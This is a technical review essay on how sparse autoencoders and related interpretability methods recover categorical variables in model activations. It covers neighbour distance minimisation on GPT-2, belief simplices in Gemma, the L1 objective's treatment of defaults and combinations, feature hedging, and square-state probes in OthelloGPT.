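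Another difficulty for recovering whole variables is that a geometry derived from word counts groups related words, which are not always mutually exclusive values of one variable. For example, "bird" and "fish" appear near each other in running text more often than unrelated words do. Like month names, they exclude each other only as descriptions of the same thing. The theory also leaves out words with several meanings and the training of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

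Unlike a word's fixed vector, its activations inside a model also depend on context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the representations of about 1,000 words shifted between a neutral prompt and prompts about, for example, a word's category or the feelings it evokes. Across models and depths, the most common direction of change accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance. The value vectors $v_k$ in the earlier formulas are thus an idealisation, since in practice each value is a cloud of points. Hu and colleagues also found that different models arrange words similarly in ways that co-occurrence does not fully explain, so word counts alone are unlikely to explain the arrangement within the network.

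### Exclusion instead of sparsity

Experiments on activations provide the best evidence that networks represent mutually exclusive values together. Elhage and colleagues had treated sparsity as the condition for superposition. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may be more fundamental, because sparsity is just one way of keeping features from occurring together.

They trained the same kind of small network as Elhage and colleagues to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, which varied independently. A quarter of the time, a group had no active feature. Otherwise it had exactly one, with a random size between 0 and 1. After training, features from different groups were always orthogonal, while features in the same group overlapped. Each group occupied a five-dimensional subspace, and the network reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variance.

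Every feature in this experiment is active 3.75% of the time, so sparsity cannot explain which features share dimensions. Two features from different groups are active together on only about 0.14% of inputs. But each group has an active member on 75% of inputs, so two groups that shared a subspace would interfere with each other on most of those inputs.

The result supports treating the variable as a unit, but not the claim that its values form a simplex. A simplex with 20 corners needs 19 dimensions, and the network used five. Five were enough because the network had to recover only one value at a time, whereas Park and colleagues' condition requires recovering every possible distribution over the values.

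How often a variable is absent also matters. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, the two groups were active together on only about 6% of inputs, and their subspaces were no longer fully orthogonal. Dorrell's condition for separate latents is easiest to meet when variables are absent this often. Separate latents may therefore suit variables that are usually absent, while subspaces may suit those that nearly always have a value, such as the previous token.

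### Neighbor distance minimization

In the small network, Huang and Hahn knew the groups in advance. To find subspaces from activations alone, they developed *neighbor distance minimization* (NDM).

A three-dimensional activation could hold two variables, one with three values represented by directions in the horizontal plane, and one with two values along the vertical axis. Every activation is the sum of one vector from each variable. The activations fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, and every point has close neighbours. When projected onto a plane that mixes the variables, they spread over the whole plane, and neighbours are further apart. Dividing the space correctly therefore makes the distances between neighbours small.

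NDM searches for such a division as follows:

1. Rotate every activation $h_n$ with an orthogonal matrix $R$, and cut the coordinates of $\hat h_n = Rh_n$ into $S$ blocks of equal size.
2. In each block $s$, find the activation $n^*$ whose coordinates $\hat h^{(s)}_{n^*}$ are closest to $\hat h^{(s)}_n$.
3. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the average of these distances:

$$\min_{R}\;\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert \hat h^{(s)}_n-\hat h^{(s)}_{n^*}\big\rVert \qquad\text{with } R^{\top}R=I.$$

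4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and divide it by their combined number of dimensions. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, and continue training until no pair exceeds it.

Huang and Hahn also give an interpretation that does not depend on exclusive features. Distances to nearest neighbours are a standard way to estimate entropy, so smaller distances mean less entropy in each block. The *total correlation* between the blocks, a measure of their dependence, is

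$$C=\sum_{s} H(X_s)-H(X_1,\dots,X_S).$$

Rotation leaves the joint entropy on the right unchanged, so reducing the entropy of the blocks reduces their dependence. Under this interpretation, NDM searches for the most independent parts of an activation, whether or not they are categorical.

On the small network with two groups, the method started with six two-dimensional blocks and merged them into two six-dimensional blocks, one for each group. In a version with four groups, pairs of blocks from the same group had normalised mutual information of about 0.5, and all other pairs were below 0.03. With more features, the division was not quite correct, because training sometimes stalled with two groups mixed in one block.

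### Tests on GPT-2

For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out what information passes through which layer. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In each of five tests, they replaced the contents of one block with those from a run on an altered input and measured how much the output changed. If a block holds the variable, replacing it should have nearly all the effect.

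In the test on years, replacing the 64 dimensions of one block out of 13 lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. Replacing the next most important block lowered it by 5.4 points.

They summarised each test with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has all of it. They considered a score above 0.6 satisfactory. Because one large block could score well by holding everything, they also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimensions and by its variance. NDM averaged 0.71 over all the scores, against 0.56 for the best alternative, which formed subspaces by clustering SAE latents. Random subspaces scored 0.21. Averages for each version of the score, over the five tests, show where the advantage comes from:

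| Effect of each block | NDM | Clustered SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Per dimension | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Per unit of variance | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Without adjustment, the methods performed almost equally well, and the clustered latents did better on two tests at layer 8, those for the position and identity of the repeated name. The gap per dimension suggests that the clustered latents' effect was concentrated in large blocks. NDM is the better method on this evidence, but groups of SAE latents also recovered a good deal of the structure.

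Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using the same five tests they scored it on, which inflates the result. This probably doesn't account for the whole advantage, since 22 of the 24 combinations of settings they tried scored above 0.56. The score also depended on the choice of text. With activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the best score was 0.61.

To find out what the blocks represent, they looked for inputs with similar activations in a given block. At one layer, separate blocks consistently encoded the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that contradict its knowledge, for instance by stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. One block of 256 dimensions affected only the model's use of what it had learned in training, and another of 64 dimensions affected only its use of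 the prompt.

But these blocks are far too large for a variable with three values, which needs at most two dimensions. NDM started with blocks of 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and only merged them, so even the smallest block could hold 16 such variables. Huang and Hahn expect that models keep variables with few values, such as sentiment, in tiny subspaces that their search did not reach. NDM also requires all subspaces to be orthogonal, which limits GPT-2's 768 dimensions to 24 blocks of this size and rules out superposition between variables. Finally, a block identifies a variable but not its values, so an auditor who found the block for a writer's attitude would still have to work out which regions of it mean "supports", "opposes" and "neutral".

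### Uncertainty over values

A subspace can also represent a model's uncertainty about a variable's value. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on hidden Markov processes, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. Because the model receives only the tokens, predicting the next one as well as possible requires a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

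Suppose there are three equally likely states, each of which emits its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. After the letter A, Bayes' rule gives the belief $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. If the state stays the same and the next letter is B, the belief becomes about $(0.47, 0.47, 0.06)$. The three numbers always sum to one, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a single state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) describes experiments by Shai and colleagues (2024) and Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers trained on such sequences developed this triangle in their activations, with positions that matched the correct beliefs.

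This complicates both accounts of a dictionary. Only one hidden state can be true at a time, but when the belief is $(0.47, 0.47, 0.06)$, a dictionary with one latent per state should have two latents active at nearly equal strength. An auditor who looks for latents that are never active together would not group them. The belief triangle and Park and colleagues' simplex both have values at the corners, but they differ between the corners. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 in one state and 0.001 in another. If an observer thinks the two states are equally likely, the token's probability is the average, about 0.45. Halfway between two final activations that produce these probabilities, the log-odds are averaged instead, and the token's probability is only about 0.09.

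A group of latents can also form a triangle without representing either a discrete value or a belief, which Levinson calls a tiling artifact. For example, one latent might respond to opposition in political speeches, another to opposition in product reviews and a third to opposition in court filings. Their directions may span a triangle, but its corners are contexts, so a position between them does not mean that the model is unsure about the writer's attitude.

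### The search for simplices in Gemma

Levinson looked for belief triangles in an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B, using a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents. Levinson first sorted the latents into 512 or 768 clusters, so that the decoder directions in each cluster lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. For each promising cluster, Levinson then computed what its latents together added to the reconstruction and fitted a simplex to the results. The fitting method, AANet, describes every point as a weighted average of a few extreme points that it learns. The weights, called barycentric coordinates, are never negative and sum to one.

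To check the procedure, Levinson applied it to a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once. The procedure recovered all five, with $R^2$, the share of variance in the true beliefs that it explained, between 0.31 and 0.89. Individual latents covered separate regions of the true belief shapes, so finding latents that tile a triangle does not rule out a belief state.

In Gemma, 13 clusters of 4 to 26 latents passed the geometric screening. Eleven had three corners and two had four. Levinson also sorted the latents into random clusters, and the three that passed the screening served as controls.

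The main test compared the barycentric coordinates with single latents. For each of 50 next tokens, Levinson fitted one linear model to predict the token's log-probability from the coordinates and others to predict it from one latent at a time. A cluster passed if the coordinates consistently predicted better than the best latent across the 50 tokens. Five of the 13 clusters passed on activations near the corners, in the interior, or both.

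The paper is inconsistent about the controls. The caption of its results table says one passed in the interior, but the table gives all three a p-value of 1.00 there, and the text says none passed. The caption is probably wrong. Even if none passed, there were only three controls. If random clusters were just as likely to pass as the selected ones, all three would still fail about 29% of the time.

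An ordinary discrete variable would also pass this test, so Levinson's conclusion that a pass rules out the tiling artifact is too strong. Suppose three equally common values give some token log-probabilities of $-1$, $-2$ and $-3$. The coordinates identify the value exactly, so they predict the log-probability perfectly. The best single latent separates only one value from the other two and explains 75% of the variance. Outperforming one latent therefore shows that several latents carry more information than one does. A fairer comparison would be with a linear model that uses all the latents in the cluster, since a dictionary with separate latents makes all of them available.

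The test may also miss real beliefs. Beliefs average probabilities, as in the example above, but the linear models predict log-probabilities. The difference can be large inside the triangle.

Levinson then tried steering the model by pushing its activation towards the target corner for each pair of corners, and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Eight of the 13 clusters had descriptions clear enough for this, and their scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. The controls scored 0.15, 0.27 and 0.36, so only one cluster did better than the best control. Each cluster's score is the best from nine combinations of steering strength and method.

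That cluster, with six latents, is the only one that both passed the prediction test and had a positive steering score. No other cluster could have done both, because the other four that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering. Levinson interprets its corners as third-person, first-person and second-person language. A belief would differ from a definite value in the interior of the triangle, but the cluster's coordinates predicted nothing there, with an average $R^2$ of $-0.003$ against 0.093 for the best latent. At each corner, a single latent accounted for at least 97% of the cluster's activity, much as it would in a dictionary with one latent per value. The automatic labels of these latents refer to programming, charitable donations and conversational phrases, which fit a set of contexts at least as well as grammatical person. The second-person corner held 8,258 of the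 10,536 activations near any corner, but the judge could rarely recognise its description in the text. Levinson suspects this corner is just the default state.

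## How the training objective treats defaults, opposites and combinations

The L1 objective produces the default state Levinson suspected when one value is common enough. Whether a value gets its own latent depends on its frequency, where its vector lies and what else is active at the same time. The loss does not depend on how the network uses the value. The calculations below mostly assume exact reconstruction, which the optimum approaches as the penalty weight $\lambda$ shrinks. Under that assumption, the losses of two dictionaries differ only in the L1 penalty.

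### The cheapest constant term

The contributions of the active latents add up to $x-b$, and every decoder direction has length one. By the triangle inequality,

$$\sum_i z_i \ge \lVert x-b\rVert,$$

with equality when a single latent points from $b$ straight at $x$. A variable with $K$ values needs at most $K$ latents of this kind, so its lowest possible average penalty is

$$C(b)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\lVert v_k-b\rVert .$$

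The remaining choice is $b$. The point with the smallest average distance to a set of points is their *geometric median*, which generalises the ordinary median to several dimensions. Dorrell derives the same result for whole datasets. The mean instead minimises the average squared distance.

Suppose three values have the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The average penalty for different positions of $b$ is:

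| Position of $b$ | Frequencies 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Centre of the triangle | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Mean of the data | 0.696 | 0.816 |
| On the most common value (or any value, if equal) | 0.566 | 0.943 |

When the frequencies are unequal, the penalty is lowest with $b$ at the common value. That value then has no penalty and needs no latent, while the other two, which together make up 40% of cases, each have a penalty of $\sqrt2$. When the frequencies are equal, the penalty is lowest with $b$ at the centre of the triangle, and all three values have a latent.

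A value does not need a majority to become the default. Moving $b$ a small step away from value 1 costs $p_1$ per unit of distance, and the most it can save is the length of the combined pull towards the other values. So $b$ stays on value 1 if

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j\ne 1} p_j\,\frac{v_j-v_1}{\lVert v_j-v_1\rVert}\Big\rVert \le p_1 .$$

When the vectors are at right angles and equally long, and the remaining values are equally common, the threshold is 50% for two values, 46% for three and 42% for twelve. If no value is common enough to pass the threshold, the pulls on $b$ must cancel at a point between the values, which means $\sum_j p_j d_j=0$. Dorrell's stability test gave the same condition for variables that are never absent.

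The default can represent the variable's absence instead of one of its values. If absence corresponds to the zero vector and the values are at right angles, $b$ stays at zero when $q_0\ge\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}$. For twelve equally common months, this holds when at least about 22% of tokens have no month. Most variables in text are absent far more often than that, so each of their values keeps its own latent. Below the threshold, the one-hot code can still pass the stability test, which compares dictionaries with the same number of active latents, but using a spare latent to represent absence would lower the loss.

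An SAE has a single vector $b$ for all variables. If each variable has its own latents, the penalty is a sum with one term per variable, and $b$ is the sum of the variables' medians. It can therefore contain the defaults of hundreds of variables with nothing to separate them. If "neutral" is the default value for a writer's attitude, an auditor will see no active latent for it, just as on a passage where the model attributes no attitude to the writer.

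The constant term $b$ also captures features that are not defaults. A feature with no latent adds squared error, and training reduces that error by moving $b$ towards the feature's mean. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features, present 25% and 20% of the time. The latent learned the more common feature, and the decoder bias contained the other at a strength of 0.2, its average over the data, even though it was usually absent.

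### Opposite pairs

Because latents cannot be negative, covering a line on both sides of $b$ takes an opposite pair of them.

A variable with two sharp values does not need a pair of opposite latents. If the values are $-1$ and $+1$ and equally common, the average penalty for any $b$ between them is $\tfrac12(b+1)+\tfrac12(1-b)=1$, the same as for one latent with $b$ at either end. If one value is more common, a single latent with $b$ at that value has a strictly lower penalty than two latents with $b$ in between. Under this objective, opposite pairs are therefore more likely to come from a quantity that varies by degrees.

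Dorrell solves the case where all activations lie on one line. The best $b$ is then the ordinary median. When more than half of the activations share the lowest value, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise the data extend to both sides of the median, and the optimum needs two opposite latents, each active at most half the time. A cluster of unusually large values does not need its own latent, because the latent that already points that way represents them with the same loss. In a simulation with ten latents available, training left only two of them active.

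In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many such pairs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. For each latent, they looked for the partner with the highest product of two cosines, one between the encoder weights and one between the decoder directions. Exact opposites score 1, because both cosines are $-1$. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but they checked the cosines separately and found none. They saw the same pattern in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

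Dense latents could still be a by-product of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. At widths of both 16,384 and 32,768, removing the dense subspace left the new SAE with far fewer dense latents, but removing the control subspace did not. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared. The activations therefore contain directions that the model uses on a large share of tokens. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they warn that the latents may span the right subspace without each lining up with one of these directions.

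Some pairs behave like a variable with two values. One pair at layer 12 switched when the topic of a document changed. In one text, one latent was active on facts about a casino and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along several pairs and had another language model judge which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge answered "unclear" in 4% of cases when the passages came from the same document and in 71% when they came from other documents. The pair may therefore represent a choice between two topics that vary by document. A label based on examples from many documents would not capture this, though Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that the latents have a fixed meaning too abstract to describe.

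Dorrell points out that the observed dense latents are never active more than half the time, as the one-line model predicts, and that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative. Designs such as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allow negative latents. Dorrell's two observations are good evidence that the split into two latents comes from the SAE. The point where both latents in a pair are inactive is only the median of the training text, so it need not mean "neutral" or "neither".

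### Two variables at once

The L1 objective mostly preserves a single variable with a few clearly distinct values, though it loses the default value. Problems arise mainly when two variables are present on the same token.

Suppose two independent variables each have two equally common values, at $\pm1$ on two perpendicular axes. The activations are the corners of a square, $(\pm1,\pm1)$. With $b$ at the centre and one latent per value, each activation needs two active latents of size 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If the four latents point at the corners instead, each activation needs only one, of size $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 29% lower for the second, which has no latent for any single value.

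Even with defaults, the separate code does not minimize the L1 penalty. With $b$ at $(-1,-1)$, it uses two latents of size 2, each active half the time, so the average penalty is again 2. Adding a third latent for the corner where both variables differ from their defaults lowers this to 1.707. It also lowers the average number of active latents from 1 to 0.75, so it would reduce an L0 penalty too.

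The saving depends on how often the values occur together. If two independent features of size 1 are each present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a latent for their combination saves $(2-\sqrt2)\,p^2$, which is about 0.15 when $p$ is one half and about 0.00006 when $p$ is one in a hundred. In a narrow dictionary, a latent is better used for something else in the second case. Variables that always have a value are the most likely to be combined, and they are also the hardest to keep as one-hot codes.

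No two of the four corner latents are ever active together, and their frequencies add up to one, so they pass the tests for grouping latents as a single variable with four values. The pair of variables does have four joint values, but the independence of the two variables no longer appears in the code. If the dictionary has only "opposes, in a formal text" and "opposes, in an informal text", it also has no latent for "opposes" alone.

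### A toy experiment and its axes

A toy experiment posted online tested nearly this case. It used the small network from Elhage and colleagues, with two-dimensional activations and four input features in two sets, $x_1,x_2$ and $y_1,y_2$. Every input had one active feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally common. The network represented $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions at right angles to the first two. The experimenters then trained SAEs on these activations.

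When the two active features always had the same size, the SAEs tended to learn the combinations, and only one of five runs found any intended direction. When the sizes varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Adding a penalty on the similarity of decoder directions did not help.

Commenters objected that the data favoured axes 45 degrees from the intended ones. When both sizes are equal, every activation lies on a diagonal, and nothing in the SAE's training data distinguishes the original axes. One of the experimenters agreed that the first dataset's true features were not the ones they had meant to give it. The diagonals are not quite the principal components of the data, as one commenter described them, because the variance is the same in every direction, but that commenter's argument about the training loss is correct.

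In the second version, latents on the diagonals have a smaller advantage, because the activations fill the whole square instead of lying on the diagonals. With latents on the intended axes, the average penalty is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. With latents on the diagonals, sizes $s$ and $t$ give a penalty of $\sqrt2\max(s,t)$, which averages $\tfrac{2\sqrt2}{3}\approx0.943$, only about 6% lower.

Inputs with a single active feature change the result, because they lie on the intended axes and their penalty is $\sqrt2$ times as large with diagonal latents. If feature sizes are independent, the intended axes have the lower average penalty once such inputs make up about 22% of the data. The experimenters tried 50% and 75%. At 75%, more SAEs found the intended features, but not reliably, and there was no clear trend across learning rates and penalty weights. The calculation assumes exact reconstruction,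 which is only an approximation for these SAEs, some of which had large penalties. Still, the objective seems to explain the combinations found with the original data, and something in training seems to explain many of the later failures.

A dictionary can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature, so reconstruction error cannot determine which axes are right. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying some latents to feature directions during training, which requires knowing those directions beforehand.

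### Very wide dictionaries

A dictionary with more latents can more easily include latents for combinations. If it reconstructs an activation from two latents with different directions, adding a latent that points straight at that activation gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. This is why Dorrell finds that, with unlimited width, there is an optimum with one latent for each ray of data, meaning each direction from $b$ in which activations lie.

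The effect of extra width depends on the shape of the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points that form a cross in two dimensions. Only four latents ended up active, one for each arm, and the other 26 were not needed. Similarly, a single categorical variable with $K$ values has at most $K$ rays however wide the dictionary is, so extra width does no harm if the values are sharp.

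Ten independent variables with three equally common values each need 30 latents if the dictionary represents them separately. They have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ joint values, and giving each joint value its own latent lowers the penalty by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Researchers already train SAEs with room for that many latents. A language model represents far more than ten variables, so no real dictionary could have a latent for every combination, but it can have latents for the most common ones.

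A nonzero penalty limits the splitting a little. With the loss as written earlier, an activation within $\lambda/2$ of $b$ gets no latent. More generally, Dorrell shows that a new latent can lower the loss only if some activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$. This also explains why separate codes are unstable when width is free. The penalty shrinks each active latent by $\lambda/2$, so two active latents at right angles give a total error of $\sqrt2\,\lambda/2$. This exceeds $\lambda/2$, so adding a latent for the combination lowers the loss.

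Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about width in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is made up of features from a fixed set, the "atoms", with at most $K$ active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries recover more. In their example, a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second word for "no sidewalk".

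To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match at all five larger sizes. If extra width simply replaced features with combinations, far fewer should have had matches.

The two results are compatible because the objectives differ. Peng and colleagues allow a fixed number of active latents and measure only the reconstruction error. Once that number is large enough to describe every input, using one latent instead of two does not improve their objective, whereas it always improves an objective with an L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues' dictionaries are also far from the limit that Dorrell describes.

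It is less certain how far the theory covers categorical variables. The proof that the atoms are unique requires every set of $K$ features to occur together somewhere, but values of the same variable never do. The recovery result has a weaker condition, which such values easily meet, that each feature in any pair must sometimes occur without the other. But both results also assume that no small combination of atoms cancels out, much like the condition that Nelson and colleagues use for unique codes. The theory therefore fits values at right angles better than values that form a simplex around their mean.

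### Too few latents

Narrow dictionaries avoid many combinations, but they have another problem, which Chanin and colleagues call *feature hedging*. When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, parts of that feature end up in the latents of correlated features.

Their simplest demonstration again uses two features at right angles, each of size 1, and an SAE with one latent. The first feature is present 25% of the time. In the anticorrelated case, the second is present 10% of the time when the first is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. The latent learned the first feature plus a negative amount of the second, in both its encoder and decoder.

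A short calculation gives the reason. Call the feature directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and suppose the latent is active exactly when the first feature is present. To minimise squared error, $b$ should match the average activation when the latent is silent, and the latent should add the difference between the two averages:

$$b=0.2\,f_2,\qquad \big(f_1+0.1\,f_2\big)-0.2\,f_2=f_1-0.1\,f_2 .$$

The SAE cannot represent the second feature, but the first contains some information about it, and using that information lowers the error.

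Sparsity does least to prevent hedging of rival values, because a stronger L1 penalty does not remove the negative part. In the encoder, that part only makes the latent less active, so it adds no activity to penalise. When Chanin and colleagues swapped the two probabilities to make the correlation positive, the latent gained a positive part of the second feature and could become active on that feature alone. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed this positive part.

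For values of one variable, though, it is not obvious that the negative part is a mistake. Suppose there are three equally common values at right angles and the dictionary has a latent only for *mine*. When the latent is silent, the average activation is halfway between the other two values. The same calculation gives the direction

$$\left(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac32\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right),$$

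which points from the centre of the triangle to the corner for *mine*. Someone who wants one latent per value would call this a contaminated direction. Someone who wants the whole variable would call it the right one, because it contrasts *mine* with its alternatives. The toy experiments count it as an error because the experimenters defined the features as separate directions in advance.

That defence does not apply to unrelated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter" only because the two rarely appear together. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a negative component alone that two features are rival values of the same variable.

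In two-feature experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that adding a second latent let the SAE recover both features, whether they were correlated or anticorrelated, even with a low L1 penalty.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly, because no one knows how many latents would be enough for a language model. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training the original SAE without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented features, those parts should move out of them, so the researchers measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted within the space spanned by the new latents. They then subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

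In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell as width increased. It was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and did not reach zero at 65,536. A separate test added a single latent, which responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of its direction was one for the "rel" attribute, which links stylesheets to a page.

The decline in hedging with width is convincing, but the hedging that remains at 65,536 latents is harder to interpret because random directions are a lenient baseline. Ordinary drift during training probably follows the directions in which activations vary most, and learned latents lie closer to those directions than random ones do. Some of the measured hedging in the widest SAEs could therefore be drift.

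### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still learn the wrong features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built activations from five orthogonal features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature was anticorrelated with the other four. They gave a BatchTopK SAE five latents, started it at the correct solution and allowed an average of 1.8 active latents instead of 2. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a negative component of the anticorrelated feature.

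They also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error. In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents reached an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare dictionaries by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct one. Starting with too few active latents and raising the number later did not fully correct the learned dictionary.

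The limit on active latents matters for variables that are always present, because each one without a default uses an active latent on every token. By this argument, a TopK SAE whose $k$ is too small for the Othello board will mix the squares no matter how wide the dictionary is. Setting the limit too high also led to mixed features, though many latents remained correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest finding the right number by choosing the one at which the decoder directions are, on average, closest to being at right angles to each other. This method picked the correct number in their toy models, and in Gemma-2-2b its choice coincided with the best performance at detecting known concepts. But all the features in those toy models are at right angles, unlike the centred directions of a variable with two or three values. Under this measure, the angles between those directions count as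 a sign of mixing even when they are correct, though a few such groups would hardly change the average over thousands of latents.

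## Square occupancy in Othello and chess models

After every move, each square of a game board has exactly one state, which a program can compute by applying the rules. Researchers can therefore check a dictionary for a model trained on game records against the true state of each square, which they can't do for a variable like a writer's attitude. Representing the board with one latent per value is also hard, because all 64 squares have a state at the same time.

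### How OthelloGPT represents a square

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

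They then trained probes, classifiers that predict a chosen property from activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while probes made of small nonlinear networks were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues closed most of this gap by labeling pieces *mine* and *yours* instead of black and white.

The labels matter because a disc's colour is the product of two other variables. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a disc belonging to the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. A disc is black when $st=+1$. If the activation represents $s$ along one direction and $t$ along another, a linear probe can't multiply them to recover the colour, though it can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares are occupied, averaged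 over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 26% of squares. The linear probes' error rates were only slightly lower.

Ownership is also more useful than colour for predicting moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled as one's own or the opponent's. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found the same gap in a smaller model of Othello on a 6×6 board, where linear probes reached 98.0% accuracy for ownership and 75.5% for colour.

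The three states of a square seem to occupy two dimensions, the most that three values need. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each square, removed from the activations the two directions that separate the square's three states, and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. Always answering *empty* would be right about 47% of the time, so the 33% makes sense only if they weighted the three states equally. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the activations contain no second copy of the state that a linear probe could find.

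Different squares also share a common structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, describe the board as squares combined with states. Their probe gives state $c$ of square $q$ the score

$$r_q^{\top}\,M(h)\,f_c,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $M(h)$ is a matrix that depends linearly on it, $r_q$ is a vector for the square and $f_c$ is a vector for the state. The same three state vectors serve all 64 squares. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fitted a version with two-dimensional state vectors. It was right on 99.2% of squares, against 99.4% for separate linear probes, with 58% as many parameters.

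The shared state vectors support treating the variable as a unit, but they do not show that the states form an equilateral triangle. The angle between state vectors changed from 131° to 105° between training runs while accuracy stayed the same, because $M$ can undo any stretching of the vectors.

### Nine of 180 square states

An experiment posted online in 2024 tested whether an SAE would find these states without labels. The experimenter trained a new OthelloGPT and fitted linear probes to its layer 6 activations. For each state of each square, the probes gave a direction contrasting that state with the average of the other two. Each direction's score was its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen board with the state scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 192 directions, 180 scored above 0.9. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares,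 which hold discs from the start.

The SAE had 1,024 latents, of which about 122 were active at a time, more than enough for one per square. The experimenter looked for single latents with an AUROC above 0.9 for any of the 180 states. Nine states had one, and all nine were *empty*. The best latent for an occupied corner square scored 0.86, the highest for any occupied state. In ten further runs with different random seeds, most of the states that had such a latent were for squares next to the centre or in the corners.

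Commenters raised several objections:

- **Model quality.** This OthelloGPT predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and even the probes were wrong on 10% of squares. But another group reported very similar results for layer 6 of the original model, so a weak model is unlikely to be the main reason.
- **SAE design.** The encoder and decoder shared their weights, the decoder had no bias, and the dictionary was only twice as wide as the activations. One commenter also thought that it needed 10 to 100 times as much training data.
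- **Layer.** Another researcher working on the original model had found single-square latents to be rarer in late layers than in middle ones.
- **Choice of features.** The network may not treat single squares as its basic features, and the L1 penalty favours latents for combinations even if it does.

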